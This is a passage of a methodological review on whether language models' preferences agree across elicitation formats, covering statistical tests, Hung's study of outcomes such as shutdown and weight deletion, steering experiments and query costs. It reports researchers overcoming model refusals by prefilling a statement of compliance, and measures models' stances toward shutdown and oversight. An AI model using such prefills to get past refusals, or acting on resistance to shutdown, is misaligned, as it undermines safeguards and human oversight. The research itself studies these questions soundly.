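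Researchers already use joint fits to combine data from different formats. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) places ratings and pairwise comparisons of images on one scale, with separate conversion parameters for each set of ratings. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does something similar for language models' abilities, and raises each factor to a power to control how much each kind of data counts. Both methods assume that the formats measure the same thing, so a good estimate from either one does not test that assumption.

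### The Swait–Louviere test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of the assumption in 1993. For two choice formats, such as pairs and lists, it has three steps:

1. Fit utilities to each format separately, and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one set of utilities to both formats, with a scale parameter for the second.
3. Subtract the pooled log-likelihood from the sum, and double the result.

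With K outcomes, each separate fit has K − 1 free utilities, because one outcome's utility is fixed at zero, so the two fits have 2K − 2 parameters in total. The pooled fit has K parameters, made up of K − 1 utilities and one scale parameter. If the formats share their utilities, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, the difference between the two counts. For 15 outcomes, a value above 22.4 would then occur about 5 per cent of the time. Ratings can replace one of the choice formats without changing the degrees of freedom, since the cut points appear in both the separate and the pooled fits.

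The test needs the scale parameter to separate a difference in noise from a difference in preferences. Suppose a language model answers each of the six pairs in the running example 100 times, at exactly the rates that utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 predict. It also picks a favourite from the full list 300 times. The list question doubles the noise, so A gets 137 picks, B 83, C 50 and D 30. An analyst who leaves out the scale parameter gets a statistic of about 29, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom, and wrongly concludes that the preferences differ. With the scale parameter, the statistic is almost zero, because only the noise differs.

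Now suppose the counts for B and C are swapped, so that B is picked 50 times and C 83 times. No scale parameter can reproduce this pattern. The test statistic is about 25, above the threshold of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom, so the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the two formats measure the same utilities.

The statistic can also be low when the formats measure different utilities. If the model picked from the list at random, a scale parameter of zero would fit perfectly and the test would find no difference. A negative scale parameter would fit even a complete reversal of the order. Researchers should therefore report the scale parameter and its margin of error alongside the test result. Ten times as many answers at the same rates would make the statistic ten times as large, so a large study can reject shared utilities over a trivial difference.

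The test can also fail because one of the formats has no stable utilities. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) provides a likelihood-ratio test of whether one set of utilities fits lists with different members. It compares the multinomial logit with a context-effect model that has n(n − 2) more parameters for n outcomes, or eight more for four outcomes. Language models often violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it makes sense to run the likelihood-ratio test first.

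Data from people usually pass the Swait–Louviere test. Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen applications, mostly to consumer and travel choices, with few serious rejections. In one application, Morikawa compared Dutch travellers' actual choices between rail and car with their graded answers to hypothetical pairs. The two sets of estimates were proportional, with a scale ratio of 0.27. Because the scale parameter is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, this ratio means that the standard deviation was about four times as large in the hypothetical answers, not the variance, as Hensher and colleagues report.

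These results may not carry over to language model studies. The travel studies compared the weights of attributes such as cost and time, and Hensher and colleagues left out the constants that capture whatever else makes an option attractive. A study that fits one number per outcome estimates only such constants, so its test is stricter.

### Predicting one format from another

A researcher may care less about whether two formats give identical utilities than about how well utilities from one format predict answers in the other. The method of predicting lists from pairs can be extended to test this for any format. The researcher uses part of the second format's data to estimate the scale parameter and, for ratings, the cut points, then predicts the remaining answers using utilities from the first format. These predictions are compared with predictions from utilities fitted to the second format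 itself. Without this comparison, a poor result could just mean that the answers in the second format are noisy.

The table applies this to the list of four above. Each figure is the average natural logarithm of the probability the prediction assigned to the outcome the model picked, so figures closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Source of the prediction | Same utilities, twice the noise | B and C swapped |
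|---|---|---|
| Guessing (25 per cent each) | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Pairs, scale parameter left at 1 | −1.356 | −1.464 |
| Pairs, scale parameter re-estimated | −1.245 | −1.294 |
| Other answers to the same list | −1.245 | −1.245 |

Even when the two formats measure identical utilities, utilities estimated from the pairs predict the list data hardly better than guessing unless we fit a new scale parameter, because the predictions are too confident. With a new scale parameter, they predict as well as utilities estimated from the list data itself. When B and C trade places, the pairs still achieve about two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. This fraction is a better guide to the size of the disagreement than a rejected hypothesis.

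The results can depend on which format is used to predict the other, since pairwise choices may predict ratings well while ratings that are mostly tied predict few pairwise choices. Either way, all repeats of a question should stay in the same part of the data, or the benchmark will look better than it is.

### Fifteen economic instruments and one utility function

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) put many ways of asking about preferences on a common scale. They gave three open-weight models ten established tests from economics and psychology and five of their own. All the tests were choices from menus of two to eleven options. For example, one asked the model to divide money between itself and a stranger, and another offered it money or a donation to an environmental cause.

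They described every option by the tokens it gives to the model (X), to another person (Y) and to the environment (E), and assigned it the utility

U = [θ_m((1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y) − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E] / 10

The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the other person. When a menu involves no other person, the terms for altruism and equality drop out. For a menu of n options, the choice rule is

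P(option j) = (1 − ε) · e^(βU_j) / Σ e^(βU_i) + ε/n

This is a multinomial logit with precision β and a probability ε of a lapse, in which the language model picks at random. Unlike ordinary noise, lapses shrink large utility gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so a scale parameter alone can't correct for a format with more lapses. With a lapse rate of 10 per cent, A would beat B in 71 per cent of answers and D in 91 per cent. In a Bradley–Terry fit to each pair, the A–B gap would shrink by 11 per cent, from 1 to 0.89, and the A–D gap by 24 per cent, from 3 to 2.28.

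Abels and colleagues gave all 15 instruments the same β and ε, so differences in noise between instruments could distort their estimates. They also weighted the answers to stop long tests from dominating, which rules out the standard likelihood-ratio test. They planned to predict each instrument from the others, but their reported consistency results compare the whole set with three games. In the games, a model and a scripted partner repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a public good, how much to pay to avert a shared loss, or how much to take from a common resource.

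The models' preferences differed between the tests and the games. With no persona in the prompt, all three models valued the other person's money about as much as their own in the tests, but hardly at all in the games. Their concern for the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games. In every combination of model and game, the model chose higher earnings for itself in the final round than utilities fitted to the tests predicted. Planning for later rounds can't explain this, since there were none.

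When the prompt did assign a persona, estimates from different games usually correlated more closely with each other than with estimates from the tests, especially for money and the environment. The games therefore had something in common that the tests did not measure. But a game also adds a partner, a history and a story about a community, so these results show that preferences changed with the situation, not necessarily with the format.

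### Controls for a fair comparison

To attribute a disagreement to the format, a researcher has to use the same outcome wording, models, temperature and reasoning settings across formats. The researcher should also randomise the order of the outcomes and any answer labels, and repeat the questions in every format.

It also helps to include a question that should get a different answer. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* tested four wordings of its question about films, and the fourth asked about fit with an audience instead of quality. If that wording had left the ranking unchanged, the comparison might not have been sensitive enough to detect a real difference.

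Researchers should count refusals separately for each format. In Hung's experiment, 92.3 per cent of answers were usable when the question described a cost in words of increasing intensity, but only 71.9 per cent were usable when it asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. The unusable answers were concentrated in three of the eight models, which Hung had to leave out of the main analysis. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 18.4 per cent of all questions and gave an answer of exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. If refusals cluster on certain outcomes, two formats can seem to disagree because their utilities are estimated from different questions.

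Finally, the researcher needs to know how much disagreement the analysis would find if the format made no difference. Hung simulated 200 studies the same size as the real one, giving each model a single set of preferences across all five formats, and ran the same analysis on them.

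## Whether the formats recover the same orderings in language models

Researchers have asked the same language models about the same outcomes in different ways, and the correlations between the resulting scores range from −0.29 to 0.99. The high correlations are mostly between very similar ways of asking. No published study appears to have compared pairwise choice, full ranking, rating and best-worst scaling together, so the evidence comes from narrower comparisons.

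### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Hung ran the broadest comparison, in August 2026, on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. It covered 15 outcomes that concern the model's own situation, such as shutdown, the deletion of its weights, memory across conversations, human oversight, repetitive work and free time. Hung presented every outcome to each model through five kinds of prompt, which Hung calls instruments, and ran the whole set five times per model at a temperature of 1.0.

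| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two outcomes | Thurstonian utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Thurstonian utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points, with an outcome of rising intensity (in numbers) attached to one option | Level at which it gives up the points |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the intensity in words | Level at which it gives up the points |
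| Exchange rate | States the rate at which one outcome trades against another | Logarithm of the rate |

Hung oriented all five scores so that a higher number means the model is more willing to accept the outcome. The scores cover pairwise choice but not multi-option choice, ranking, rating or best-worst questions.

### Generalisability theory

To find out how much the instrument matters, Hung used generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It divides the variation in a set of scores among the things that produced it. A small invented case shows the idea. Two models judge the new species (A) and the kayak (D), once in pairwise choices and once in ratings. On a common scale and without noise, A leads D by these amounts:

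| | Pairs | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The overall average of 2 is the preference for A over D that both models and both formats share. The row averages are equal, as are the column averages, so neither the model nor the format changes the strength of that preference on average. Every cell still differs from 2 by 1, and this variation comes from the combination of model and format. Pairs and ratings therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which model prefers A more strongly, even though A is ahead of D in all four cells.

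Hung compared averages of real scores in the same way as in the invented table. Utilities, levels and log rates have different units, so Hung first rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hung then compared the averages with an analysis of variance, using the five repeats to estimate how much of each difference noise alone would produce.

| Source of variation | Meaning | Share |
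|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The ordering that all models and instruments share | 17.9% |
| Instrument and outcome | Changes to the ordering that an instrument causes in every model | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | A model's own departures from the shared ordering, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | A model's own departures that depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Repeats | Differences between one run and the next | 31.1% |

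The much-quoted result compares the two rows for a model's own departures. Their variances are 0.0279 and 0.1963, so the share that depends on the instrument is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876, or 87.6 per cent.

A share above zero would be normal even if all five instruments measured the same utilities, because their estimates differ in precision. For example, a Thurstonian fit used 30 comparisons per score, while a ramp used only five levels. Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one set of preferences. The share averaged 0.278 across these studies, exceeded 0.365 in only 5 per cent of them, and reached at most 0.442. Removing any one instrument or any one model from the real data left the share between 0.784 and 0.934.

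### From differences between models to one model's ordering

The 87.6 per cent figure describes differences between models. It would be 100 per cent in the invented case above, even though everyone there agrees on the ordering. The five models in Hung's main analysis have fairly similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there are few stable differences for the instruments to detect.

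A different ratio of Hung's variances measures how much of one model's whole ordering stays the same when the instrument changes. The stable part is the shared ordering plus the model's own stable departures from it, 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. The part that changes with the instrument is 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. The stable part is therefore 30 per cent of the total. Two of these instruments, picked at random and free of noise, would give orderings for the same model that correlate at about 0.30, which is higher than the headline figure suggests but still low.

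Hung also reports a generalisability coefficient, the proportion of the variance in a model's measured departures that new instruments and new repeats would reproduce. With n instruments and r repeats, it is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(n × r)).

Hung's coefficient is 0.348 with five instruments and five repeats, and 0.051 with one of each. Hung applies the lower figure to the published studies that use a single instrument. It is probably too low for them, since most collect far more answers than one of Hung's runs, but the coefficient for one instrument cannot exceed 0.124 (0.0279/0.2242) however many answers a study collects. Doubling the repeats to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments to ten raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, if the new ones differed from each other as much as these five do.

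The coefficient varies widely between outcomes. It is highest for human oversight (0.894), followed by criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746). It is zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations. A zero means the instruments could not reliably distinguish between models on that outcome, not that the models are indifferent to it. The 0.894 is for an average over five instruments. For a single instrument with five repeats, Hung's variances for human oversight imply a coefficient of only 0.63.

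### Where the instruments agreed

Averaged over all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction correlate at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps correlate at 0.86. Forced choice correlates at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp. These last two correlations have wide margins of error because there are only fifteen outcomes (−0.50 to 0.52 and −0.70 to 0.26), but both ranges are entirely below the range for the correlation between the two ramps (0.62 to 0.95).

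Hung had to write the verbal ramp's wording for favourable outcomes, because the original covered only unfavourable ones, and acknowledges that a mistake in the direction of that wording could have made the correlation negative. A complete reversal is hard to believe, since correcting it would change the correlation between the ramps from 0.86 to −0.86. A mistake that affected only the favourable outcomes remains possible. Even with the sign reversed, though, a correlation of +0.29 would be poor agreement.

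More basically, ramps and choices might disagree because the levels on one outcome's ramp need not match those on another's. A ramp records how intense an outcome has to become before the model gives up its points, but level 2 of criticism may be trivial while level 2 of a cut in computing power is serious. Ordering outcomes by these levels compares positions on 15 separate scales, whereas a forced choice compares the outcomes themselves. For four outcomes, the verbal ramp varied probability, delay, duration or number instead of intensity. Without those four, the share that depends on the instrument falls from 87.6 to 77.7 per cent.

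The near-zero correlations are good evidence that researchers cannot substitute a ramp for a forced choice, but weaker evidence that the models lack a single ordering, because the two methods are not equivalent ways to measure one.

### Refusals and constant answers

Models refused to answer the exchange-rate question in 8.6 per cent of calls. Across all the instruments, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, Claude Opus 4.8 in 63.3 per cent of calls, and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with different post-training, in 37.1 per cent. Hermes's answers often reached the length limit.

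The variance analysis requires a score in every cell, so Hung dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama. Hung kept Gemini 3.1 Pro, although 96 per cent of its exchange rates were exactly zero. Standardising a nearly constant set of scores magnifies the few that differ, which could exaggerate the disagreement between the exchange rates and the other instruments. This cannot explain the whole result, because the share stayed high when Hung left out either Gemini or the exchange rates.

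Unusable answers can also make models appear to have different preferences. Hermes and Llama share the same base weights, but their profiles correlate at only 0.05. Hung had predicted a difference, reasoning that preferences come from post-training. But Hermes's profile may be mostly noise, since it correlates at no more than 0.26 with that of any other model.

### Choosing and rating the same conversations

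The Center for AI Safety compared pairwise choice with rating. According to Williams, the researchers placed transcripts of conversations in a model's context as though it had taken part in them, then asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" In separate prompts, they showed the model a single transcript and asked how happy it had made the model feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, the correlation between the utilities from the choices and the ratings averaged 0.47.

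If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means they put about 66 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated scores. Noise must account for some of the disagreement. With the reliabilities from the earlier example (0.90 and 0.60), correcting for noise would raise the correlation to 0.64.

The two formats agreed more closely in larger and more capable models. These models may have a more definite ordering for both formats to detect. They may also use the seven-point scale better, or have a clearer idea of how a well-behaved assistant should answer. The correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

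In an experiment, the Center for AI Safety optimised texts and images so that models would prefer them in forced choices. These inputs, which it calls euphorics, also raised the models' self-reported happiness. Since the ratings had no part in the optimisation, this suggests that choices and ratings have something in common. However, the published text for Qwen 2.5 72B includes the words "loved, happy, content, at peace", so a model that had just read it might well report happiness for that reason alone. The images look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, smiley faces and a laughing baby. Because these inputs are extreme, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether choices and ratings agree on the order of two ordinary conversations.

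Williams doubts that such scores measure something like pleasure and pain. Besides goals and value judgements, the answers could reflect role-play or the model's false belief that it has feelings. Agreement between formats does not rule out these explanations, because a model that believes assistants enjoy creative work and dislike insults would express that belief in both choices and ratings. A more capable model would probably do so more consistently. The correlation of 0.47 is therefore some evidence for a common ordering, but it does not show what that ordering represents.

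### Pairs against rankings

Pairwise choice and full ranking agreed much more closely in a study from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible recipients of donations. For each of the 2,556 pairs, they asked five times which recipient has the most positive impact on the world, alternating the order of the two. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer, from most to least good for the world, and shuffled the list each time. The Spearman correlation between the two orderings was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

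The pairwise scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every recipient started each run at 1,500 points, and the researchers updated the ratings only once, at the end. Because the starting points were equal, each rating is just the recipient's number of wins on a different scale, so the agreement between formats does not depend on an elaborate statistical model.

Even with a correlation of 0.92, the two formats put about one pair in eight in opposite orders. The models could handle both formats, because their alphabetical orderings from the two correlated at 0.999 or more. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each recipient's rating is based on up to 355 pairwise answers, but its place in the direct ranking is the median from only five rankings. Slama and colleagues do not report how well one direct ranking predicts another, so the share of the disagreement due to noise is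 unknown.

They went on to ask for advice about donations, which allows a comparison between changing the format and changing the question:

| Compared with the pairwise question about impact | Recipients | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking by impact | 36 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Pairwise choice of whom to donate to | 72 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 among all recipients | 36 | 0.80–0.91 |

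Changing the question while still using pairs altered the order less than keeping the question and switching from pairs to a ranking. The difference is small and the rankings are noisier, but the table does not suggest that format matters much less than the content of the question. The division of money, which asks for a number for each recipient, agreed least with the others.

The study measures opinions about how much good an organisation or other recipient does. A model could answer both pairs and rankings from what it has read about the recipients' reputations, in which case the two formats should agree. It is an open question whether they agree as closely when the outcomes concern the model itself.

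Slama and colleagues also had to overcome many refusals. They either told the model to begin its answer with a statement of compliance or wrote that opening for it, and they repeated a question up to 100 times. When they asked for donation advice without the prepared opening, all five models refused more often over recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Refusals were especially common when both recipients ranked low, so discarding refusals would make the ranking least reliable at the bottom.

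### Neutral answers

A pairwise question can also let a model decline to take sides. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how this option affects the measured agreement between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. They compared how the two kinds of preference order 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Stated preferences came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and revealed preferences came from 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favours certain values. Both use pairwise choice, so the experiment keeps the basic format the same and varies the answers on offer, including the neutral answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

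| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the orderings | Correlation of agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the Spearman correlation for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The last column covers the 16 models with a published capability score. More capable models showed closer agreement under only one of the three protocols, so any link between agreement and capability may depend on which answers the researcher allows.

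Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains both the rise and the collapse. In the abstract questions, models gave a neutral answer between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. At the lower rate, about 62 pairs remain, all ones where the model has a clear opinion. This removes the near-ties, each of which would have counted as a full win for one side in a forced choice. At a rate of 95 per cent, only six pairs would remain, and linking 16 values in a single ordering takes at least 15. Many models were neutral in most of the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings rested on few answers. The collapse therefore shows that too few decisive answers were left to measure the models' values, and isn't evidence that the values changed.

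Leaving out neutral answers also distorts the spacing of utilities. Suppose outcome A is 1 logit better than B, and a model answers "equal" whenever the noisy difference between them is less than 1 logit in either direction. With logistic noise, it picks A in 50.0 per cent of answers, B in 11.9 per cent and "equal" in 38.1 per cent. Discarding the neutral answers gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.43, and counting each one as half a win for each outcome gives 0.80. An ordered logit with "equal" as its middle category recovers the gap of 1. "Depends" is harder to treat as a middle category, because a model may give that answer when two values conflict sharply and are not close to each other.

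In a smaller experiment, *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between 12 tasks, either in free text, where they could refuse, or in a structured reply that forced a choice. The fitted utilities put the same tasks above and below "Do nothing" in both formats, but the distances from it differed, for some tasks by more than sampling error would explain. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which made the free-text utilities of those tasks especially uncertain.

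Agreement on which tasks ranked above doing nothing was easy to achieve, because ten of the tasks were the five Claude Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least in an earlier Anthropic study, and few tasks fell in between. A difference in scale could explain part of the change in distances, but the experiment did not estimate a scale parameter. Besides adding the option to refuse, free text also gave the models room to reason before they chose.

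### Steering choices and ratings from inside the model

If one internal state drives both choices and ratings, changing that state should change both. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested this in Gemma 3 27B. It fitted utilities to the model's pairwise choices among 10,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict a task's utility. The probe read the activations while the model processed a single task, yet its predictions correlated at 0.86 with utilities from pairwise choices among new tasks.

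This is a kind of agreement between formats, since a state that arises without any comparison predicts how a task will do in one. Part of the agreement could come from plain facts about the task, such as whether it is a mathematics problem. To check, the researchers trained probes on some topics and tested them on others. The correlation was 0.82 for the model's own activations and only 0.35 for a separate program that encodes the meaning of the text.

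The researchers then tried steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations as it runs. For 300 pairs without a clear favourite, they added the direction at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. This shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 per cent, while random directions had almost no effect. The same direction also moved the ratings of single tasks from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

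Steering at the words of the task changed choices but had no noticeable effect on ratings. Ratings changed only when the researchers steered at the marker that opens the model's turn or during its reply, and the effect was clear in two of three answer formats. Steering that late might make any answer more positive without changing how the model values the task. Asking for a rating unrelated to liking, such as how long a task would take, would help rule this out.

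*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much stronger effect on choices. Steering the same model at a different layer moved the probability of choosing a task from about 1 to about 99 per cent. A direction derived from the model's ordinary assistant persona also controlled its choices when it played other characters, including an evil one with very different preferences. There is good evidence that an internal direction can control pairwise choices in this model, but only preliminary evidence that the same direction controls ratings.

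### Why the results differ

The similarity between two formats explains much of how well their results agree. Self-prediction asks the forced-choice question in the future tense, and the two correlate at 0.99. A ranking shows several recipients together and asks for an order, much as a pairwise choice does. A rating removes the comparison and adds a numerical scale. Each of these changes can reverse preferences in people, and the correlation with forced choice drops to 0.47. A ramp replaces the question with a game about points, and its results no longer agree with forced choice.

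Agreement between formats also depends on which outcomes are compared. Suppose two formats measure the same utilities, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. If the utilities on the list have a standard deviation of 3, the formats will correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90, but if it is 1, they will correlate at 0.50. A list that runs from much-admired to much-disliked recipients will therefore make any two formats look more consistent than a list of similar conversations will. Models also refuse some subjects more than others. Developers train them in how to talk about shutdown or their own memory, so one wording of a question about these may elicit a trained answer that another does not.

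Noise is harder to judge because most of the studies don't report reliability separately for each format, but it may affect ratings most. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, stated preferences often correlated with behaviour, though only in some models and conditions, while answers to a wellbeing questionnaire were generally inconsistent across prompts with the same meaning. Ratings that are inconsistent across rewordings can't agree closely with pairwise choices.

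All five models in Hung's main analysis gave usable answers more than 98 per cent of the time, yet their orderings still depended heavily on the instrument, so weak models are not the main explanation. The situation described in a prompt can also matter, as it did in the games of Abels and colleagues.

The largest gap in the evidence would be easy to fill. A model could rank Hung's 15 outcomes directly, as Slama's models ranked 36 recipients. If those rankings matched the forced choices, the ramps would look like the exception. If they did not, the close agreement between pairs and rankings would probably come from the questions about charity and reputation rather than from the two formats.

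## What each format costs and how much each answer tells

Asking a language model about every pair of 100 outcomes takes thousands of prompts, while rating each outcome once takes only a hundred. But a pairwise study can skip most pairs, and a single round of ratings leaves many outcomes tied. Comparing the formats fairly means weighing the compute each answer takes against the information it adds about the model's utilities.

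### Calls and tokens for 100 outcomes

A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, which means 9,900 calls if the researcher shows each pair in both orders. Providers usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so the cost also depends on the length of each prompt. The table assumes 40 tokens of instructions and 15 tokens per outcome, roughly the size of the prompts Mazeika and colleagues used.

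| Way of asking | Calls | Tokens per prompt | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, both orders | 9,900 | 70 | 693,000 |
| Every pair, one order | 4,950 | 70 | 346,500 |
| Best-worst sets of four | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Rankings of ten, three per outcome | 30 | 190 | 5,700 |
| One rating per outcome | 100 | 55 | 5,500 |
| One ranking of all 100 | 1 | 1,540 | 1,540 |

The 200 best-worst sets follow a rule of two sets per item, which *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) describes as enough for reliable scores. That rule comes from work with human annotators. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected ten answers to each set, so one answer per set from a language model is much less data.

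A set of four uses only 43 per cent more tokens than a pair here, because both prompts include the same instructions. If each outcome were a 300-token conversation, a pair would use 640 tokens and a set 1,240, nearly twice as many.

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* counts a ranked list of ten as five pairwise calls to account for its length. In its simulation of 1,000 texts, three rounds of ten-item rankings used the equivalent of 1,500 calls and produced an order that had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the true order. Twenty-four rounds of pairs used 12,000 calls and reached 0.92. The two formats also performed similarly when GPT-5 nano judged which news sentences were biased, with an accuracy of 78.4 per cent from lists and 79.6 per cent from pairs.

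In a small engineering test in *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a language model ranked 15 test cases in one call for $0.02, while comparing all 105 pairs cost $0.47. The two resulting rankings correlated with a reference order at 0.864 and 0.854. The single call was about 23 times cheaper rather than 105 times, presumably because its prompt was much longer than each pairwise prompt.

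If a model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before each answer, 9,900 pairwise calls need nearly 4 million extra tokens, and the length of the prompt hardly affects the total cost. Output tokens also usually cost more than input tokens. Researchers can't always avoid this expense by turning reasoning off. Hung left it on for all eight models, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error whenever it was off.

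### The most an answer can convey

Bits measure how much information an answer conveys. An answer with m possibilities conveys at most log₂ m bits, and it conveys that much when all the possibilities are equally likely. For example, a question with two equally likely answers yields one bit.

| Format | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2 | 1 |
| Choice of one from four | 4 | 2 |
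| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.81 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.58 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 |

There are 100! possible orders of 100 outcomes, so identifying the right one takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. One rating per outcome supplies at most 281 bits, so it can't determine the full order. Two hundred best-worst sets supply up to 717 bits. The 9,900 pairwise answers supply up to 9,900 bits, far more than the order contains, so a researcher can leave most of them out.

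*ListK* (2026) points out that a ranking carries more information per token than pairwise answers do, which makes long lists look especially efficient. But it also reports that general-purpose language models are poor at ranking lists.

### Why the real yield is lower

A predictable answer gives the researcher little information. In the running example, the model picks the new species (A) over the kayak (D) in about 95 per cent of answers. A researcher who already knows this gains only 0.28 bits on average from another answer.

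Noise also reduces the information in each answer. Suppose the researcher knows that two outcomes are one logit apart but not which one the model prefers. The model picks the preferred outcome 73 per cent of the time, so one answer gives only 0.16 bits of information about the order. If the outcomes were three logits apart, one answer would give 0.72 bits.

Ratings lose information when most answers fall on the same point of the scale. With the generous cut points from the section on ratings, the new species gets a 7 in 95 per cent of answers. The entropy of its rating is only 0.35 bits out of a possible 2.81, and most of that variation is noise.

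The parts of a long response also depend on each other. If a model misreads one outcome in a ranking of ten and puts it last when it belongs first, all nine pairs that include it are wrong. Nine separate pairwise prompts would give the model nine chances to read it correctly.

Even without such mistakes, a ranking is worth fewer pairwise answers than the number of pairs it contains. Under the multinomial logit, a pick carries information p_i × p_j about the gap between outcomes i and j, where p_i and p_j are their probabilities of being the pick. (This is Fisher information, which determines how precise an estimate can be.) For two equally attractive outcomes it is ½ × ½ = ¼. With k equally attractive outcomes there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each contributing 1/k², so the total is

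(k − 1)/(2k), or 2(k − 1)/k times the information in one pairwise answer.

A pick from four therefore gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise answers, and no single pick is worth more than two, however long the list. A best-worst answer combines a pick from four with a pick from three, so it is worth 1.5 + 1.33 = 2.83 pairwise answers, although it orders five pairs. A ranking of four is worth 3.83 pairwise answers, and a ranking of ten is worth about 14, although it orders 45 pairs.

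### Asking about a fraction of the pairs

Leaving pairs out does the most to reduce the number of queries pairwise choice needs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted utilities to 10,000 tasks, which form about 50 million pairs. It chose pairs by the method of Mazeika and colleagues and compared each task about 15 times. Each comparison involves two tasks, so this took about 75,000 comparisons, or 0.15 per cent of the pairs. Utilities from three repeat runs with different random seeds correlated with the originals at 0.94.

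Those answers cannot have determined the exact order of the tasks, which would take about 118,000 bits. A correlation can be high without the exact order, because it depends mainly on placing tasks in roughly the right part of the scale.

The 10,000 tasks ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests, so wide gaps in utility were common. The correlation between runs would be lower on a more uniform list, as would agreement between formats. With fifteen comparisons per outcome, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 logits if the outcomes are close in utility. Two runs would correlate at about 0.94 if the true utilities had a standard deviation of 2, but at only 0.80 if it were 1.

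If each of 100 outcomes appears in 15 comparisons, there are 750 pairs, which take 1,500 calls and 105,000 tokens when asked in both orders. That is less than a sixth of the tokens the complete design uses, but five times as many as 200 best-worst sets use. The saving grows with the number of outcomes, because token use now rises in proportion to that number rather than to its square. Hung also compared only some of the pairs, using 60 forced-choice calls for each run of 15 outcomes instead of the 210 needed to ask every pair in both orders.

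### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

Researchers usually estimate how often a model picks A by asking repeatedly. But before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and some providers return these figures. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit reduction of this distribution. For a pairwise choice, the researcher reads the probabilities q of the two labels and rescales them to add up to 1:

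P(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

Here q(A) should include every token that counts as the answer A, such as the letter with a space before it.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, measured how much this saves. They had GPT-4o choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. They ran each of the 16 Pampers prices 1,000 times. The model could phrase its answer freely, so they located the first token that settled the choice and read the probabilities at that token.

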